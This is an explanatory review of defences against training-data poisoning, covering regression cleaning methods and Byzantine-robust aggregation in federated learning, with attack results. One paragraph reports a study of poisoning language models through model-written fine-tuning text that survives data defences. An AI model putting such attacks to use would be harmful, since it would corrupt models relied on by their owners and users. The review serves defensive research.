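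More trusted data did not always help. When λ was relearned, logistic regression had a lower error with a smaller trusted set on the digits and clothes, but with a larger one on the photographs. A larger set helps the defender choose the right λ, but this attacker can also see the set and use it to make poison that does more general damage. An attacker who couldn't see the trusted data would lose that advantage.

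The defence's main limit is that it needs clean data. Defenders usually choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training set and uses one part to check a model trained on the rest. If the training set contains poison, every part may contain some, leaving the defender with no reliable data to check against. For organisations with a clean set, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, recommend readjusting such settings regularly, because a value that suited earlier data may be too weak against a new attack.

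### Defending without trusted data

The same four researchers have since turned to regression, where a model predicts a number such as a house price. They reported their results in January 2026 in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026). By then, Muñoz-González had moved to the University of Alcalá in Spain and Carnerero-Cano to IBM Research in Dublin.

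Their attack combines damage and stealth in one objective, as pGAN does. The stealth term favours points about one standard deviation from the line that a model would learn from clean data, so each poisoned value is about as far off as an ordinary noisy measurement. Each such point does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers argue that getting that many is realistic with data from connected sensors, because many devices share the same flaw and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with little extra effort.

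They tested existing defences on four datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and keeps only the examples that fit it best. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences left the model less accurate than having no defence at all, because they removed clean data and kept poisoned data. Some defences also failed against attacks that weren't designed to be stealthy, once more than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

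*Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Muñoz-González supervised with Lupu, offers a way to calculate when such defences fail. It defines a model's "poisonability" by the number of poisoning points at which the poison fits the poisoned model as well, on average, as the clean data do. Suppose that honest readings average 10 with a variance of 0.5, that every poisoned reading is 11, and that the model learns the mean. At 25% poison, the mean is 10.25 and the average squared error is 0.5625 for both groups. With any more poison, the honest readings fit worse on average, so a defence that discards the worst-fitting data tends to discard honest readings and keep poisoned ones. In one constructed example in the 2026 paper, TRIM began to fail at about 24% poison, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of points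 to remove.

Their alternative, BayesClean, uses a model that estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The defender discards points that fall outside a band around the prediction, which is wider where the model is less certain. Poisoned points that conflict with the clean data raise the estimated noise and widen the band, so the defender discards fewer clean points. BayesClean needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the share of poison. It matched other defences when there was little poison and beat most of them when the share passed 20% to 30%. It was less reliable for neural networks, where it sometimes made results worse. The attacks also weren't designed to defeat BayesClean, so it hasn't been tested in the way the 2018 filter was with pGAN.

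The same problem arises on a larger scale in language models. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on poisoned text written by other models, then measured how often the fine-tuned models mentioned a chosen target. The attack could survive defences applied to the training data. Mixing in clean text weakened it, but a defender would need enough trusted text to do this.

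## Can many parties train a model together when some are malicious?

Filtering and relabelling require the defender to see the training examples. In federated learning the defender can't, because each participant, or client, keeps its data and shares only what it has learned from it. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

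Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model to all the clients or a selection of them. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the result, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round. The formula for combining them is the aggregation rule. The standard one, Federated Averaging, weights each client's parameters by the amount of data it holds:

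w_new = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k stands for the parameters from client k, n_k is the number of training examples that client has, and n is the total.

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and nine of them send the value 1 for some parameter. If the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends −59, since (9 − 59) / 10 = −5. It can produce any other average the same way if it can roughly guess what the others will send. A client that may send arbitrary updates, through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine client, and one is enough to ruin the model. A malicious client can also follow the training procedure but use mislabelled data, which gives it less control over the update but makes the attack harder to detect.

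### Adaptive Federated Averaging

Researchers had already proposed more robust rules. Multi-Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours. The server averages only the updates with the lowest scores. The coordinate-wise median, which Dong Yin and colleagues studied in 2018, takes the middle value of each parameter separately. In the example above, it gives 1 whatever the tenth client sends.

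Neither rule accounts for how much data each client has or stops a bad client from sending useless updates round after round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA) to do both.

The server first averages the clients' parameters, weighting each client by how much data it has and by an estimate of its reliability, which starts at 0.5 for every client. It then computes the cosine similarity between this average and each client's parameters. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

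A bad client can stand out at either end of this scale. One that trained on wrong labels will usually have a low similarity to the average. One that sends enormous values drags the average towards itself, so its own similarity is close to 1 and the honest clients look like the odd ones out. To decide where to look, the server compares the mean of the similarities with their median. If the mean is lower, the suspects are at the bottom, and the server discards every update that is more than ξ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it discards those more than ξ standard deviations above. (The paper's prose misprints this second inequality, but the pseudocode has it right.)

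For example, suppose seven honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 and three bad ones have 0.3. The mean is 0.72, the median 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.275. With ξ at its starting value of 2, the cutoff is 0.35, so the server discards the three bad updates. It then averages the remaining updates, raises ξ by 0.5 to avoid discarding too many honest clients, and checks again. It stops when it finds nothing more to discard.

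The bad clients fall only just below the cutoff here because their presence increases the standard deviation. If they made up a third of the clients instead of 30%, the cutoff would drop to about 0.33, and a little natural variation could put some of them above it. The next pass, with its looser threshold, might then miss them too.

After each round, the server updates its estimate of each client's reliability, the probability that the client sends good updates. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose two parameters act as counts of good and bad updates. Every client starts at Beta(3, 3). An accepted update adds 1 to the first parameter, and a discarded one adds 1 to the second. The expected reliability is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, and the server uses it as the client's weight in the next round. The server permanently blocks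 a client once the probability that its reliability is at most one half exceeds 0.95.

A client whose first five updates are all bad ends up at Beta(3, 8). Its expected reliability is 3/11, or about 0.27, and the probability that its reliability is at most one half is 0.945, just short of the threshold. A sixth bad update raises that to 0.967. The paper reports that blocking takes at least five rounds, which doesn't quite match the stated threshold. (In one place it gives the threshold as 0.5, but that would block a client after a single bad update.)

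Old updates count as much as recent ones, so a client that sent 20 good updates before turning malicious could send about 33 bad ones before the server blocked it. The server could still discard each bad update as it arrived.

### How it performed

Muñoz-González and his co-authors tested AFA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Spambase emails, with 10 or 100 clients. In the attack scenarios, 30% of the clients were bad. These clients sent random updates, trained with every label set to zero (label flipping), or trained on noisy inputs. The table gives the error on MNIST, averaged over ten splits of the data. The last column is the server's time per round with 100 honest clients.

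| Aggregation rule | No attack, 10 clients | Random updates, 10 clients | Label flipping, 10 clients | Label flipping, 100 clients | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFA | 2.80% | 2.99% | 2.96% | 3.98% | 0.35 s |
| Federated Averaging | 2.56% | 90.03% | 8.48% | 90.20% | 0.03 s |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.82% | 3.17% | 11.55% | 7.32% | 3.68 s |
| Multi-Krum | 3.96% | 4.01% | 78.98% | 4.62% | 4.51 s |

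With 10 clients, Multi-Krum failed under label flipping, though how badly varied widely between splits. It no longer failed with 100 clients. Across all 32 combinations of dataset, scenario and number of clients, AFA did significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and significantly worse in one. It did significantly better than the median in 20 and significantly worse in two. AFA is faster than Multi-Krum because it compares each update only with the average, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates.

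AFA blocked every bad client on three of the datasets, usually within ten rounds. On CIFAR-10 it blocked only 20% of the noisy clients with 10 clients in total, and 2.7% with 100. Missing them did little harm, since the noise barely affected plain averaging on that dataset either.

The trials were favourable to AFA in some ways. The method assumes that more than half the clients in each round are honest, and the trials kept well within that limit. They also split the data equally, although one of AFA's claimed advantages is that it accounts for unequal amounts. None of the malicious clients tried to evade AFA's defences. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that AFA, like its rivals, may be vulnerable to subtler attacks.

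### Attacks tailored to the rule

Other researchers were already designing such attacks. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) found that four supposedly robust methods had substantially higher error rates when the attacker chose its updates by optimization. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr included AFA among their targets in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021).

Their attacker starts from an average of honest updates and adds a push in a harmful direction:

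malicious update = honest average + γ × harmful direction

A larger γ does more damage but makes the update easier to detect. The attacker therefore simulates the server's rule and searches for the largest γ at which the rule still accepts the malicious updates. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 20% of the clients. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost when the attacker knew both the rule and the honest clients' updates.

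| Dataset | AFA | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 | 18.6 | 4.4 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 3.4 | 21.4 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet model | 47.0 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 77.0 | 78.8 | 30.2 |

AFA was the most robust of the seven rules on MNIST and Purchase, so its good results in 2019 were not simply due to weak attacks. But on CIFAR-10 it lost more accuracy than Multi-Krum or the median, and on FEMNIST the model became almost useless. Each client in FEMNIST has one person's handwriting, so updates from honest clients differ a lot, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

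The attack worked nearly as well against AFA on CIFAR-10 when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates and estimated them from the data on its own clients, causing a drop of 46.8 points. Not knowing the server's rule made almost no difference on FEMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the drop to 22.2 points. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, suggest exploiting this by having the server pick its rule at random each round from a secret list. As long as the list stays secret, an attacker can't tailor its updates to one rule, and the expected damage falls from the worst case to something closer to an average over the rules.

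### How many clients can an attacker control?

In a large system, a share of 20% or 30% is a very large number of devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker would need 250 million Android devices to control 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations. They consider far smaller shares realistic and argue that federated learning is highly robust in practice.

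With 0.1% of clients training on poisoned data, accuracy under plain averaging fell by 2 points on FEMNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker could choose the updates directly, controlling 0.01% of clients was enough to cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase. "Highly robust" seems too generous a description of plain averaging if one client in 10,000 can do that much damage. The case for simple defences is stronger, because robust rules kept the loss below one point in most settings with 1% of clients compromised. One of these rules, norm-bounding, scales down any update longer than a fixed limit, and it protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, but its first two authors also wrote the 2021 attack paper, so they had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

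These shares apply to services with thousands or millions of devices. If four hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely because the members are bound by contracts and use professionally maintained software, but their experiments don't test this argument about how organisations behave. AFA's trials used 10 or 100 clients, which is closer to the hospital example than to Gboard.

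A low overall share of malicious clients also doesn't guarantee a low share in every round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses that the limit on malicious clients applies to those taking part in each round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about 14% of rounds will have no honest majority. AFA's trials avoided this problem because every client took part in every round until the server blocked it.

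### When honest clients differ

AFA treats unusual updates as suspect, but an honest client with unusual data also sends unusual updates. Stefán Páll Sturluson, Muñoz-González and others at Imperial worked on this problem in *FedRAD* (2021), which evaluates each client by its model's predictions instead of its parameters.

In FedRAD, the server runs every client's model on a set of unlabelled examples that it holds. For each example and each class, it records which model gave the median output. A client's score is the number of times its model gave the median, and the server uses these scores as weights when it averages the models. It then trains the averaged model to match the median outputs. The median matters because these outputs have no upper limit. If nine models give values between 1 and 5 and a tenth gives 1,005, the mean is about 103, but the median stays at 3.

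The experiments used MNIST with 30 clients, ten of them bad. When the bad clients sent noisy parameters and the data was spread evenly, AFA's average error was 71%, against 5.4% for FedRAD. AFA's results varied widely across the five runs, so it probably worked in some and failed in others. With uneven data, AFA's error rose to about 90%, no better than guessing among ten digits. FedRAD's error was 5.9% with moderately uneven data and 12.6% with very uneven data. When the bad clients flipped labels instead, AFA did no better than plain averaging, even on evenly spread data.

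This is much worse than AFA's 3% to 4% error against random updates on the same dataset in 2019. The share of bad clients was only slightly higher, at a third instead of 30%, but AFA's cutoff leaves little margin at that level. The training settings also differed, and Sturluson and colleagues don't investigate the discrepancy. AFA still blocked a single faulty client, even when the data was uneven.

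Real groups of hospitals are even more uneven. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules, though not AFA, on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Multi-Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one bad one, so it offers no guarantee to a group of four. Rules that ignored how much data each hospital had tended to give less weight to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was a Swiss hospital with 30 patients, which had 49% to 66% of the influence it would have had under equal weighting.

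Weighting updates by data size created a different problem. In a collection of skin images, one centre held 53.4% of the training data, so a weighted median copied that centre's update. When that centre was malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by 25.1 points with the weighted median and 3.8 points with the unweighted one. Malkani recommends that servers filter updates first and apply weights afterwards. AFA applies weights before filtering, because it compares each client's update with a weighted average. Its trials gave clients equal shares of the data, so they couldn't test whether this is dangerous.

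Malkani also shows that tests can make a defence look worse than it is. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, unweighted robust rules lost between 10.9 and 13.3 points. Most of that loss came from the absence of the centre's honest data, and would have occurred even if the centre had left the group instead of attacking.

### Inspecting updates and keeping them private

Clients join a federated system to keep their data private, but the updates they share can reveal information about that data. For instance, an outsider may work out whether a particular patient's record was used in training. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on what the client shares. The noise also makes honest updates look less alike, which hampers rules that compare them.

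Grama, Musat and colleagues, including Muñoz-González, tested the combination on two small medical datasets in *Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2020). They divided the heart disease records among five clients, one faulty and one malicious. With differential privacy, AFA and the median reached an error of about 9%, while plain averaging and Multi-Krum failed. AFA blocked both bad clients, but also one of the three honest ones. This didn't hurt the final model, though a real hospital might object to being excluded.

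They also tried k-anonymity, which makes details such as age less precise until each record matches at least k − 1 others. With k set to 4 and bad clients present, every rule failed on the heart data. The paper concludes that AFA consistently does best when there are bad clients, but Multi-Krum did best under differential privacy in the paper's diabetes experiment. The heart disease test set had only 46 patients, so one wrong diagnosis changes the error by about two percentage points.

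Secure averaging is a stricter form of protection in which the server learns only the average of the updates. AFA and Multi-Krum can't work with it because they have to compare individual updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) proposes a rule that still provides some robustness. The rule approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, by computing a small number of secure averages. However, the server can't tell which clients are bad, so it can't block them.

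FedRAD needs unlabelled data on the server, which may be hard to obtain in a field like medicine. Sturluson and colleagues tried replacing the unlabelled images with random noise. The noise worked about as well as the images against faulty clients, but with ten label-flipping clients the error was 90%, even when the data was spread evenly across clients.

### Newer aggregation rules

Researchers keep proposing rules, and most do well in the papers that introduce them. Zhang and colleagues observe that authors usually test defences in isolation against a limited set of attacks. In *ByzFL* (2025), González, Guerraoui and colleagues add that differences in code, assumptions and measures make the results hard to compare. Their software runs each rule against a whole set of attacks and reports its accuracy under the worst one.

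Worst-case scores can differ greatly from typical ones. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), the geometric median rule scored above 90% against five attacks but 9% against a sixth. The paper's own rule never fell below 92% in the same comparison. Unlike AFA, however, it needs an estimate of the number of bad clients, as do Multi-Krum and several other rules.

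*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients out of ten. Every existing rule it tested failed against at least one of three attacks. Multi-Krum withstood crude attacks, but its accuracy fell to 38.7% when the malicious updates stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. Plain averaging did well against that attack, but its accuracy collapsed under random noise. The paper's new rule, FedTether, did well against all three attacks, though they weren't designed to defeat it.

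Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argue in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) that this race is becoming too demanding and that older rules need only a small addition. In each round, their server finds the client update farthest from the extreme values, adds several copies of it to the pool, and then applies the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. The copies make the pool more uniform, so outliers have less influence. In tests against 12 attacks on six datasets, this method did better than existing robust methods. Like AFA, it requires most clients to be honest, and the server still has to see each client's update.
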